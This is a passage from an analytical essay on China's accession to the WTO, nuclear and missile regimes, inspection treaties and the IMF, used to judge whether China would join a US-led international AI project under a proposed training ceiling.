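| Section 15, dumping | Disregard Chinese prices and costs when calculating duties | The central clause on 11 December 2016 |
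| Section 15, subsidies | Measure Chinese subsidies against prices outside China | No end date |
| Section 16, safeguard | Restrict Chinese goods alone when imports surged | 11 December 2013 |
| Textile safeguard | Limit the growth of Chinese textile and clothing imports | 1 January 2009 |
| Section 18, reviews | Examine China's compliance every year for eight years, and once more | By the tenth year after entry |

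Section 15 did the most lasting damage to exporters. *Dumping* means selling a product abroad for less than its normal value, which is usually its price at home. If dumped imports injure a country's producers, that country may charge a duty of up to the difference between the two prices. A state-controlled price is a poor measure of normal value, so Section 15 let other members disregard Chinese prices and costs unless the Chinese producers could "clearly show" that their industry worked under market conditions. Investigators could then use prices or costs from a third country instead.

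Suppose a Chinese company sells a bicycle for $100 both at home and abroad. Under the ordinary method, there is no duty because the two prices match. But suppose investigators decide a similar bicycle costs $140 in a third country and treat that as the normal value. The gap is then $40, so the duty is 40% and the foreign buyer pays $140. The next table adds two more cases, ignoring shipping and other taxes. In one, the company has become more efficient and charges $80 everywhere. In the other, it really is dumping, because it charges $90 abroad and $100 at home.

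| Price in China | Export price | Ordinary duty | Buyer pays | Duty under section 15 | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | none | $100 | 40% | $140 |
| $80 | $80 | none | $80 | 75% | $140 |
| $100 | $90 | 11% | $100 | 56% | $140 |

The buyer pays $140 in every case, so the duty takes away the company's whole cost advantage, including any part that comes from lower wages or better factories. But importing countries also had a serious argument. If a state bank lends to the factory at a loss and a state mill sells it cheap steel, $100 is not a real market price either, and the ordinary method would miss the problem completely.

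Section 16 created a safeguard that applied only to imports from China, whereas an ordinary WTO safeguard applies to imports from everywhere. It also set a lower standard of harm. An ordinary safeguard requires serious injury to domestic producers, but Section 16 required only "market disruption", meaning a rapid rise in imports that was a significant cause of material injury. If 60 days of consultation failed, the importing country could restrict the goods. China could not retaliate for two years, or three if the imports had risen in absolute terms. A third country could then impose its own limits if it feared the diverted goods would enter its market. In 2009 the US used the safeguard to put a 35% tariff on Chinese tyres.

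The textile safeguard let an importing country limit the growth of most Chinese textile shipments to 7.5% a year. Without it, China would have been free to sell as much as it could once the worldwide system of textile quotas ended in 2005.

The reviews in section 18 were frequent but had few consequences. China went through nine of these special reviews in its first ten years as a member, while other countries of its rank in trade faced a general policy review every four years. In each round, sixteen WTO bodies examined China's compliance and reported to the General Council, in which every member sits. The council could only make recommendations. China could also use the reviews to complain about how other members were keeping their promises to it.

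### The duties that did not expire

A *WTO-plus obligation* is a duty in one country's terms of entry that goes beyond what ordinary members accept. Earlier newcomers had taken on a few, but their protocols had a standard text of no more than two pages. The main text of China's protocol ran to 11 pages, and the protocol also had nine annexes and incorporated 143 paragraphs from the working party's report.

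Some of these duties concerned how China governed. It had to publish trade measures before enforcing them and give the public time to comment. It had to answer questions about them from any person or company, normally within 30 days, and let people appeal official decisions in court. It also had to translate every trade-related law and regulation, national or local, into English, French or Spanish within 90 days after it took effect. Qin thought the translation requirement was nearly impossible to meet, and by the end of 2002 American officials were already reporting that China had fallen behind.

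Other commitments concerned the basic workings of China's economy. China promised to let markets set prices in every sector apart from a list of exceptions, and not to influence the commercial decisions of state-owned companies. It also promised not to make foreign investors hand over technology in return for permission to invest. WTO rules did not require any of this from other members. Qin points out that the promise about prices would hardly have been a burden for countries that already had market economies.

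Before China joined, some WTO members warned that extra duties for newcomers would create two classes of member. *The WTO-Plus Obligations*, a chapter in a WTO book, disputes this, arguing that every accession is a separate negotiation with its own result, and that the legal system has to develop, so later entrants can't expect the terms that earlier ones got. The first point explains how members came to have different duties, but those duties are still unequal. The second would be stronger if the older members had accepted the new duties too.

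Qin objects that the protocol never gave a reason for treating China differently. The reason appears to have been China's size, and she doubts that a legal system should have special rules for one member on that basis. She supported many of the reforms themselves. *20 Years On China's Role in the Multilateral Trading System*, a Chinese assessment two decades later, still calls the conditions "broad, deep and even demanding".

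So only some of the inferior terms that China accepted were temporary. The dumping clause, the two safeguards and the reviews, which most openly marked China as a lesser member, had end dates. The WTO-plus duties and the special subsidy rules did not, and removing them would require an amendment to the WTO agreement, which is extremely hard to get.

### What happened when section 15 ran out

Even the expiry dates were less certain than they looked. In 2003 Qin wrote that the special anti-dumping provisions would expire after 15 years, and Beijing understood them the same way. But under the text, only subparagraph (a)(ii) expires then, which lets importing countries disregard Chinese prices when producers fail to prove market conditions. The opening words of the section, which offer a choice between Chinese prices and another method, have no expiry date. Neither does subparagraph (a)(i), which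 requires importing countries to use Chinese prices when producers do prove them.

China argued that once the clause expired, no country had a legal basis for using another method, so its exporters had to get ordinary treatment. Opponents argued that the remaining words must still have some legal effect. *Interpreting Paragraph 15 of China's Protocol of Accession*, a 2014 article, found no promise in the text that China would automatically become a market economy at the end of 2016, and argued that such a "sudden death" would destroy an approach based on the facts of each case. The two claims are partly compatible, because importing countries might owe China's exporters the ordinary calculation without having to declare that China has a market economy.

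On 12 December 2016, the day after the deadline, China filed complaints against the US and the European Union and pressed ahead with the European one. During the case, the EU replaced its list of non-market economies with a rule that let it disregard prices in any country where the state seriously distorted them. In June 2019 the judges suspended the case at China's request, which many observers took as a sign that a draft ruling had gone against China. China did not revive the case within the 12 months that WTO rules allow, so it lapsed in June 2020 without a published decision. The US still treats China as a non-market economy in dumping cases.

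In 2001 Beijing accepted a penalty on the understanding that it would end, but its main trading partners found ways to continue it. Chinese negotiators will presumably therefore examine any future sunset clause more carefully.

### Rulings and complaints

Membership also made China subject to WTO panels, which hear disputes between members somewhat like a court. China has been both defendant and complainant. It declared the South China Sea award void, but it has never done that with a WTO ruling.

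China's compliance has depended on the subject. One WTO-plus duty required it to abolish taxes on exports, except those on listed products, although ordinary members may tax exports freely. *The Predicament of China's "WTO-Plus" Obligation to Eliminate Export Duties* (Qin 2012) examines a case that China lost in 2012 over its restrictions on exports of industrial raw materials. The judges held that China could not defend the taxes under the general exceptions for conservation and health, because the clause in its protocol did not refer to them. Qin had warned nine years earlier that the protocol left the role of such exceptions unclear. The duty proved stricter than it looked when China signed, but China removed the disputed taxes.

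China was slower to act on a January 2010 ruling about its policy of letting only state companies import books, films and music. It argued that it needed the restriction to protect public morals, and lost. Qin concluded in an article on the case that complying would mean restructuring the censorship system, which China was apparently not prepared to do. In 2012 China settled the film part of the dispute by agreeing with Washington to let in more foreign films.

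American officials complain more broadly that China joined a club for market economies without becoming a market economy. In a statement on the 2024 report, published by USTR (2025), Trade Representative Katherine Tai said that after 23 years as a member China "still embraces a state-directed, non-market approach". The latest report, USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026), came out in March 2026. Its sections on specific concerns include one on translations, the task Qin had thought nearly impossible. In October a senior US trade official accused Beijing of aiming to dominate entire industries worldwide, according to The Star's *US criticises China's WTO compliance as industry groups mount complaints* (2026).

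Yet USTR has also conceded that broken rules are the smaller part of the problem. An earlier report, quoted by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, attributes the "vast majority of the harm" to China's state-led economy and not to "periodic non-compliance with existing WTO rules". Henry Gao writes in *WTO Reform and China* that most current complaints concern features of the Chinese economy that predate 2001. The founders knew about these features when they admitted China and expected membership to change them. This evidence suggests that detailed terms of entry can change laws and tariffs but are much less likely to change how the Communist Party runs the economy.

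Beijing rejects the whole charge. When USTR published its report in February 2024, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) replied that China had "fulfilled its promises to the WTO" and accused Washington of trade bullying, according to the South China Morning Post's *China slams US ‘smear tactics’ in WTO assessment*. The ministry has also published an annual report on US compliance since 2023, and it accused the US of double standards in industrial policy in the October 2025 edition (MOFCOM, 2025).

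China has given up one privilege voluntarily. In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced at the United Nations that China would not seek new *special and differential treatment*, the easier terms that developing countries can claim, in current or future WTO negotiations. China still calls itself a developing country and keeps the rights it already has. It probably gave up little, since its 2001 terms had already denied it several of these privileges. But Washington had demanded such a step for years, and Beijing took it when it could present it as its own decision.

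### An equal vote

To join the WTO, China accepted heavier obligations, closer inspection and rules that others had written, but not a smaller vote. It has had one vote, the same as the US, since the day it joined. WTO members normally decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. If consensus fails, they can decide by a majority of the votes cast.

The equal vote also protected China from later changes to the terms. An amendment that alters members' rights and duties binds only the members that accept it, so the US could demand harsh terms before China joined but could not make them harsher afterwards without China's consent. MacAskill's draft treaty seems to offer no such protection, because the US alone could lower the ceiling on AI training after China joined.

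China can also use WTO rules against the countries that wrote them. In January 2026 a WTO panel found that American clean energy subsidies broke the rules and called on the US to withdraw them (MOFCOM, 2026). The ruling may have little practical effect. The US has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body for years, and the body has lacked enough judges to hear a case since 2019, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. The US could block appointments because they require consensus, which gives China the same veto.

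## Nuclear and missile agreements: joined, followed from outside, refused

At the WTO, China accepted heavier obligations than other members because it expected more trade, and it got an equal vote. Arms agreements bring much less money and affect a country's security more directly, so they are a harder test of what Beijing will sign. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but as a member of the higher of its two classes. It copied the rules of a group that restricts missile exports, which has never admitted it. Since 2019 it has refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear forces with the US and Russia.

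### The treaty with two classes of member

The NPT opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. Under Article IX, a country counts as a nuclear-weapon state if it "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. A country that tested later can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, gives the two classes very different duties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handles inspection through *safeguards*, which check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material into weapons.

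| | Nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | May keep them, but must not pass them on or help others get them | Must not make or acquire them |
| Inspection | No duty to accept it | Must accept IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material |
| Disarmament | Must negotiate in good faith | The same |
| Amendments | Each can veto | Only those on the IAEA's board can veto |
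| Leaving | Three months' notice, with reasons | The same |

China tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964, before the treaty's cut-off date, so the treaty put it in the higher class with the US, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. It got this status even though the People's Republic had not helped write the treaty and did not yet hold China's seat at the United Nations.

Beijing denounced the treaty anyway. In the 1970s it called the NPT a conspiracy by the two superpowers to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, according to *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, an article from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. It also complained that the nuclear-weapon states had not promised to refrain from using their weapons against countries that had none. Both complaints were about how the treaty treated its lower class of members, the states without nuclear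 weapons, to which China would never have belonged. The complaints suited a government that presented itself as the champion of poorer countries. Staying out also left China free to export nuclear technology without the treaty's conditions.

China's position softened in the 1980s. It joined the IAEA in 1984 and, according to CGTN, came to see the treaty as good for peace and development. This official explanation leaves out the pressures China faced at the time. After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, it was short of diplomatic support. In June 1991 France announced that it would join the treaty, which would have left China as the only nuclear-weapon state still outside it. Premier Li Peng announced China's decision to join that August, while hosting the Japanese prime minister, the first leader of a major Western-aligned economy to visit since the crackdown. China joined on 9 March 1992,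 according to a treaty list from UNRCPD, the UN's disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific.

China's accession to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is weak evidence that it would accept a junior place in a US-led AI body. China joined late, on terms that others had written and that it had called unjust for two decades. But it kept its weapons, was exempt from compulsory inspection and gained a veto over amendments. Its main new obligation was to stop selling nuclear material or equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states unless the IAEA could inspect the material.

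India is a better guide to how a large country reacts to being offered the lower class of membership. It first tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off for recognised nuclear powers, so it could join only by giving up its weapons programme and opening its civilian plants to inspectors. It never joined, and built an arsenal outside the treaty. Some of its reasons, including its rivalry with China, were particular to India. Still, MacAskill's plan gives the founders powers that no latecomer can acquire, so China would be closer to India's position than to the one it had in 1992, when it joined the treaty as a recognised nuclear power.

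### The missile group that kept China out

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal group of governments that restrict their exports of missiles and missile parts. The US and six allies set it up in 1987. It has no treaty and no inspectors. Each member applies common guidelines and a common list of controlled items, called the annex, through its own export licences. The strictest limits cover missiles that can carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 kilometres.

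China's promises to follow these guidelines came out of bargaining with Washington. In 1991 the US sanctioned two Chinese companies for selling missile technology to Pakistan, and it lifted the sanctions the next year after Beijing promised in writing to follow the guidelines. It imposed sanctions again in 1993, also over sales to Pakistan, and lifted them after China made a firmer promise in October 1994. According to DIIS, a Danish research institute, China pledged in November 2000 not to help any country develop ballistic missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons. In return, Washington waived penalties for past sales and agreed to resume licensing American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets.

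China went further in August 2002, when it issued export regulations that mirrored the guidelines and annex of the MTCR, a Western group to which it did not belong. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2011) says that China "borrowed" both documents.

China then asked to join the MTCR. *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups* (Kerr and Boese) dates the start of talks to 10 February 2004. By June the group's chairman had promised to give China's application "positive consideration", according to a Chinese spokesman quoted in Rediff's *China ready to join MTCR to control missile proliferation* (2004). An Arms Control Association article reposted by China Digital Times dates the application itself to July, so the June remark may have referred to something less formal.

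The Arms Control Association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, published shortly before the members met in Seoul in October 2004, argued that admitting China would reward Beijing's reforms and make backsliding less likely. The 34 members failed to agree because of China's alleged failure to meet the group's standards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China*. Their public statement did not mention China. They did not take up the question in Madrid in 2005, because American and British officials still doubted that Beijing was carrying out its pledges.

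DIIS reports that the group's representatives were largely satisfied with China's control lists. The members doubted whether officials in Beijing were enforcing them when state-owned companies stood to profit from a sale. Washington may have had another motive for keeping China out. *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, from the Arms Control Association, notes that a pledge to Washington to follow the guidelines can exempt a country from sanctions under American export law. Membership could have given China similar protection from sanctions, which Washington had used to extract China's promises.

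More than twenty years later, China is still not a member. *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a reference page that the American non-profit NTI stopped updating in April 2026, lists 35 members and describes China's application as under review. India, one of the 35, joined in 2016.

China kept its missile export rules after the regime turned it down, and in 2011 its foreign ministry still said the regime played a "certain positive role". But keeping a law demands little of a government if officials enforce it selectively, and complaints about China's enforcement continued. Most of the public evidence comes from American officials and intelligence, so outsiders can't easily judge how serious the breaches were.

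China also did not become a recognised "unilateral adherent", as the outsiders Estonia, Latvia and Kazakhstan did by formally accepting the guidelines and annex, including later changes to them. China adopted a version of the rules as they stood and kept the power to decide which later changes to copy. It would not have that choice over MacAskill's training ceiling.

### Admission to the nuclear suppliers' group

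The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) does for civilian nuclear exports roughly what the MTCR does for missiles. Like the MTCR, it is voluntary and its members decide by consensus. China applied on 26 January 2004, a few weeks before its missile talks began, and the group admitted it that May. NTI saw the admission as a sign that China was willing to help stop nuclear proliferation, and expected China to use the group to put its new export policies into practice.

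The two groups probably gave different answers because China's nuclear record was better than its missile record. By 2004 it was an NPT member and had cut off most of its nuclear cooperation with Iran under American pressure, but its missile companies still had a worse reputation. The NSG also had a reason to want China inside, since a growing supplier of reactors outside the group could undercut the group's rules.

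Joining the NSG gave China the same veto as the founders. China has used it since 2016 to block India's application, arguing that members should belong to the NPT. It also sold more reactors to Pakistan after joining, although the group's rules generally forbid such sales to countries without full IAEA safeguards. China said that an agreement from before 2004 covered the first of these sales, and the US disagreed. The missile group and the NSG both offer warnings for anyone designing an AI body. The missile group's members had little control over Chinese exports after keeping China out, and the NSG's members gave China a say over who could join next when they admitted it.

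Both applications show that Chinese leaders will apply to join a Western-built group and adopt its rules beforehand. Neither group had a lower class of member, though, so China was seeking equal membership both times.

### Socialisation or American pressure

Two books offer competing explanations of why China became more cooperative on arms control. The Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argues in *Social States* (2008) that taking part in international institutions changed how Chinese officials behaved. Evan Medeiros, who later advised President Barack Obama on Asia, gives more weight to American pressure in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007).

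Johnston calls the process *socialisation* and describes three ways it can work. In mimicking, diplomats who are new to a forum copy its procedures because they don't yet know what else to do. In persuasion, they come to believe the arguments they hear there. In social influence, they respond to praise and shame, but their beliefs stay the same.

Johnston's best case for social influence is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. China signed it on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature and less than two months after China's last announced test. The ban made it harder for China to modernise its warheads. China had carried out about 45 tests and the US more than a thousand, so American scientists had far more data for maintaining and improving their weapons without testing. Johnston finds little sign that anyone rewarded China for signing or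 forced it to. In his account, Chinese leaders did not want to be seen wrecking a treaty that most of the world supported, including many developing countries.

Medeiros studies exports of nuclear and missile technology between 1980 and 2004. He finds that American diplomacy, which combined sanctions and rewards, did much to produce China's commitments, although Beijing responded less when relations were bad or when it wanted to punish Washington for selling arms to Taiwan. The missile pledges fit this explanation very well, because Washington accompanied each one by lifting sanctions or promising a reward. He also describes a growing community of Chinese arms control specialists who argued for restraint inside the government, which is close to what Johnston would predict.

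The two books mostly explain different agreements, and each is persuasive about the ones it explains. American pressure alone would have given China little reason to sign a test ban that limited its own nuclear weapons programme, and socialisation alone would not explain why its missile promises followed the sanctions so closely. It is less clear which explanation fits the NPT. France's decision threatened to leave China isolated, as Johnston would stress, but Beijing also badly needed to repair its relations with Washington and Tokyo.

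An allied AI consortium would have difficulty using either social influence or pressure on China. Social influence works when Beijing cares about the audience, and it would care less about nine US-aligned founders than about a negotiation that included most of the developing world. Pressure requires something that China wants and cannot get elsewhere. Satellite launches met that condition in 2000, and advanced chips might now. But the missile pledges suggest that pressure produces promises and laws more reliably than enforcement. Both books' coverage also ends by 2004, when China was much weaker and more anxious for American approval.

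### What inspectors may see

China accepts a good deal of foreign inspection, but the terms vary greatly by treaty. The same rules apply to the US in each case below.

| Agreement | Where inspectors may go in China | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Civilian nuclear sites that China has listed | China writes the list, and the IAEA picks from it |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, routine inspections | Declared military and industrial sites | The treaty's inspectorate |
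| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections | Any suspected site | Any member, unless three-quarters of the executive council object |
| Test ban, which is not in force | The area of a suspected test | At least 30 of the executive council's 51 members must agree |

The NPT does not require China to accept IAEA safeguards, but China has volunteered for a limited version. According to *In the Nuclear Field*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China signed its safeguards agreement in September 1988, and the agreement took effect a year later. The other four nuclear-weapon states have similar arrangements. China can remove sites from the list of those open to inspection, and its weapons plants were never on it. These inspections therefore show very little about how China would treat inspectors it could not refuse.

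Beijing defends this control as a principle. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, argues that countries should practise nuclear transparency voluntarily and according to their own conditions. It gives priority to openness about "intentions and policies", and offers China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the most practical example. Other countries cannot learn from that promise how many warheads China has or where it keeps them.

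The Chemical Weapons Convention goes much further. It bans chemical weapons for everyone, with no privileged class, and its inspectors visit ordinary chemical factories as well as military sites. China ratified it on 25 April 1997, the same day as the US. By the end of 2024, China had received 701 inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to the white paper. That is about 25 a year, and more than any other member has received.

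The total mostly reflects the size of China's chemical industry, because China has also declared more industrial facilities than any other country. But Beijing could have resisted the visits, and instead it built a national system to handle them. China also benefits from the convention, which obliges Japan to pay for destroying the large numbers of chemical weapons its troops left in China at the end of the Second World War. China says these weapons have poisoned more than 2,000 people since the war and that Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying them.

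No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so China has not had to admit foreign inspectors at short notice to a site it wanted to hide. In the test ban negotiations three years after signing the convention, China tried to make inspections harder to start. It wanted each one to need approval from two-thirds of the 51-member executive council, or 34 members, and settled for 30. The test ban therefore requires a majority to approve an inspection, whereas under the chemical convention an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it.

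Neither China nor the US has ratified the test ban, and it cannot take effect until both do. China has nevertheless built part of the monitoring network. The white paper lists five stations that detect radioactive particles or seismic waves, all certified since December 2016, and another in Kunming, certified in August 2025, that detects very low-frequency sound. Such stations collect data without foreign inspectors entering a weapons site.

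The US alleges that China broke its commitment in June 2020 by setting off an extremely small nuclear explosion, equal to 10 tons of TNT. If confirmed, the explosion would violate the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). American officials said in September 2026 that they had been discussing the matter quietly with Beijing. CNN then reported that Washington had considered mutual visits to test sites and that China had proposed mutual visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied making that proposal. The denial matters because exchanging visits would go far beyond anything China accepts from the IAEA, although governments sometimes deny ideas they have raised in private.

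China's record suggests that it will accept routine inspections of industrial sites when the US faces the same rules and the inspectors work for an international body. It has been far more guarded about military sites and inspections that a rival could easily trigger, which is a bad sign for any plan to inspect data centres that do both commercial and military work.

### Refusing three-way nuclear talks

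New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, roughly those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers. In his first term, President Donald Trump began pressing for a deal that would include China. China has consistently refused, saying its arsenal is much smaller, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

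In July 2020 Fu Cong, then the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, said that China would gladly join the talks the next day if the US came down to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. The ministry was still making the same argument on 16 October 2026, when its spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China's forces were not remotely on the same scale as those of the US and Russia, and that asking it to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible (Sputnik, *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应*, 2026).

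China's arsenal is, as claimed, much smaller than those of the US and Russia. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that in January 2026 China had about 620 warheads and Russia had perhaps 4,400 available for use. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, gives a range of 3,700 to 4,400 for the US and Russia, which puts the US at the lower end. The table applies two possible cuts to these estimates. The second uses a figure from Trump, who told Fox News that China had responded to his requests by asking whether he would give up 2,000 weapons.

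| | Estimated usable warheads, January 2026 | If all three halve their stockpiles | If the US and Russia each give up 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Russia | 4,400 | 2,200 | 2,400 |
| China | 620 | 310 | 620 |

Equal percentage cuts or a freeze would leave the US with six times as many warheads as China, as it has now. Even if the US gave up 2,000 warheads, it would have nearly three times as many as China. An equal ceiling would avoid this problem, but one high enough for Washington to accept would allow China a huge build-up. Kristensen and Korda think China may have had up to 34 warheads deployed in January 2026, so it could accept New START's limit of 1,550 and still add more than 1,500. It is hard to find a formula that both countries would prefer to no deal.

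Verification would also be riskier for China than for the United States or Russia. New START let those two countries each conduct up to 18 inspections a year. A country with thousands of warheads can reveal where many of them are and still retaliate after an attack, but a country with a few hundred relies more on its enemy not knowing where its warheads are.

Beijing's argument is getting weaker, though, because China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. It already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the US or Russia. But even 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 would be only about a quarter of either the US or Russian stockpile, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. China can therefore keep making its argument for years while it builds more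 weapons. Its white paper says that all nuclear-weapon states should join disarmament talks "when conditions are ripe", after the countries with the largest arsenals have made drastic cuts, but doesn't give a number that China would accept.

China refused because a deal made now might fix its forces at a fraction of America's, not because of unequal rank. It would have negotiated the text as one of three parties, and nobody asked it to sign a finished treaty or take a smaller vote. An offer of equal membership in an AI body could also fail if the body's rules froze an American lead.

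New START expired on 5 February 2026. Trump had already turned down President Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits while the two sides negotiated a new agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that included China. After Xi's state visit in September, the White House repeated that Trump wanted three-way talks with Russia and China, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Трамп выступил за трехсторонние переговоры с РФ и КНР по вооружениям* (2026). Russia says that if China joins, the American allies Britain and France should too.

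Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In Xinhua's published text, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration contains no limits, timetable or plan for arms control negotiations. The leaders also stressed state consent and warned the International Criminal Court and "other similar bodies" against abusing their jurisdiction, a warning close to China's complaint about the South China Sea tribunal.

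The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi's published remarks did not repeat the demand that the US and Russia make deep cuts first. This could be a small opening. But Mao Ning had called such talks impossible only five weeks earlier, and a host has reasons to leave an awkward demand out of a summit speech. China and the US last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023. Beijing declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, so even a dialogue that would not limit China's arsenal may depend on other disputes.

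## A minority vote at the IMF and a new bank in Beijing

Every arms agreement that China joined gave it the same rights as the US, and the WTO gave it the same vote. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial crises, and the World Bank, which finances development, gave it neither. The US led the creation of both at the end of the Second World War and holds far more votes in them than China does. China has been in both since 1980 and has kept contributing money. In 2016 it also opened the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), where it is the only member that can block major decisions by itself.

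### How the IMF counts votes

Each IMF member has a quota, which determines how much it must pay in, how much it can borrow and most of its voting power. A member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of quota (the SDR is the IMF's unit of account). Members also share 5.5% of all votes equally, which slightly favours small countries, according to the IMF. China's quota of about SDR 30.5 billion gives it nearly 305,000 votes, and its equal share adds only about 1,460.

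A formula guides the size of each quota. Output counts for half, openness to trade and finance for 30%, economic variability for 15% and reserves for 5%, and a final adjustment narrows the gap between large and small members. But quotas change only when members approve new ones with an 85% majority.

Most everyday IMF decisions need only half the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). Major policy decisions need 85%. The US is the only country that can block a major decision alone, because its 16.49% of the votes leaves all the other members together about one and a half points short of 85%.

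Stopping an IMF quota increase takes slightly more than 15% of quotas, so China would need several partners. The five early members of the BRICS group (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) together hold 14.82%, going by the country figures in the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). Adding Indonesia, which joined the group in 2025, would take them above the threshold.

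### Taking over China's seat

The Nationalist government joined the IMF and the World Bank as a founding member in 1945 and kept both seats after it fled to Taiwan. In 1980, after years of negotiation, both organisations recognised the People's Republic as China's representative, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). Beijing thus took over a founder's seat and avoided an accession process like the one it later went through at the WTO. It still had to accept 35-year-old rules that it had not written.

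An IMF member must pay its quota, with up to a quarter in SDRs or a widely accepted currency such as the dollar and the rest in its own currency (Beijing Review, 2010). China also had to let IMF staff review its economic policies regularly. In return, it could borrow from both institutions, and the government in Taipei lost its place in them.

The reviews were much easier for China to accept than WTO rulings, because the IMF has little power over a country that doesn't need its money. The IMF attaches conditions to its loans, and China last took one in the 1980s. Having a small vote matters little to a member when the decisions rarely bind it. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, by contrast, the project's decisions would bind China whenever a Chinese company planned a large training run.

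The World Bank gave China more practical benefits. It has committed about $70 billion to 454 projects there, according to the World Bank's *China* (2026), and Chinese officials have valued the expertise that came with the loans. Chinese companies, most of them state-owned, also win about a fifth by value of the construction contracts that the World Bank and the regional development banks finance worldwide. But lending to China by the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank fell from $4.3 billion in 2020 to $2 billion in 2025, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a planned phase-out "an important milestone", according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

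China accepted a compromise over Taiwan to join the Asian Development Bank in 1986. Taiwan, a member since 1966, kept its membership, but the bank began listing it as "Taipei, China", a name Taiwanese officials still object to. MacAskill's suggestion that Taiwan might join the AI project later as Chinese Taipei therefore has a precedent that Beijing has tolerated for forty years.

### Five years in Congress

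By 2010 China had the world's second-largest economy and about 3.8% of the votes at the IMF. That December the IMF's governors approved a reform that would double total quotas and raise China's vote to about 6.1%, making it the third-largest member after the US and Japan. The World Bank also agreed a reform in 2010, which raised China's vote in the bank's main lending arm from 2.77% to 4.42%, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank shareholding review* (2025).

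The IMF reform needed acceptance by 113 members with 85% of the votes, so it could not take effect without the US, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014). The US had to give up very little. Its share of the vote would fall from 16.7% to 16.5%, which was still enough for a veto. Its total commitments would not rise, because the money would move into the quota from a supplementary fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2015). Congress nevertheless waited until December 2015 to authorise the reform. By 21 January 2016, 149 members with 94.04% of the votes had accepted it, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017), and it took effect five days later.

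The table compares each country's votes with its share of world output. The output shares are based on IMF projections for 2026 from Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* and Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026*. The American figure for the World Bank comes from the World Bank's *United States* (2026).

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| IMF votes before the 2010 reform | 3.8% | 16.7% |
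| IMF votes now | 6.1% | 16.5% |
| World Bank votes now (main lending arm) | 5.75% | 16.05% |
| World output, at market exchange rates | 16.7% | 25.7% |
| AIIB votes now | 26.4% | not a member |

Both countries have fewer IMF votes than their output would suggest, but China has little more than a third of its proportionate share, while the US has nearly two-thirds. The US chose a smaller share to make room for new members, while paying less and keeping its veto. The comparison also depends on how output is measured. Adjusted for price differences, China's economy is $11.7 trillion larger than America's, according to Statistics Times' *Projected world GDP ranking* (2026), and the IMF's formula gives price-adjusted output a 40% weight in its output figure.

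If China's IMF vote matched its share of world output, even at market exchange rates, it would exceed 15% and give China a veto. The United States would then no longer be the only member able to block a major decision alone, so a large correction would be a much harder concession than the small one that Congress delayed for five years.

### The reviews since then

The next agreed increase in quotas would not change any member's share. In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50% rise for every member, again subject to consent from members with 85% of quotas. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented, including China but not the US. The US holds about 17.4% of quotas, so the increase could not reach the threshold without it.

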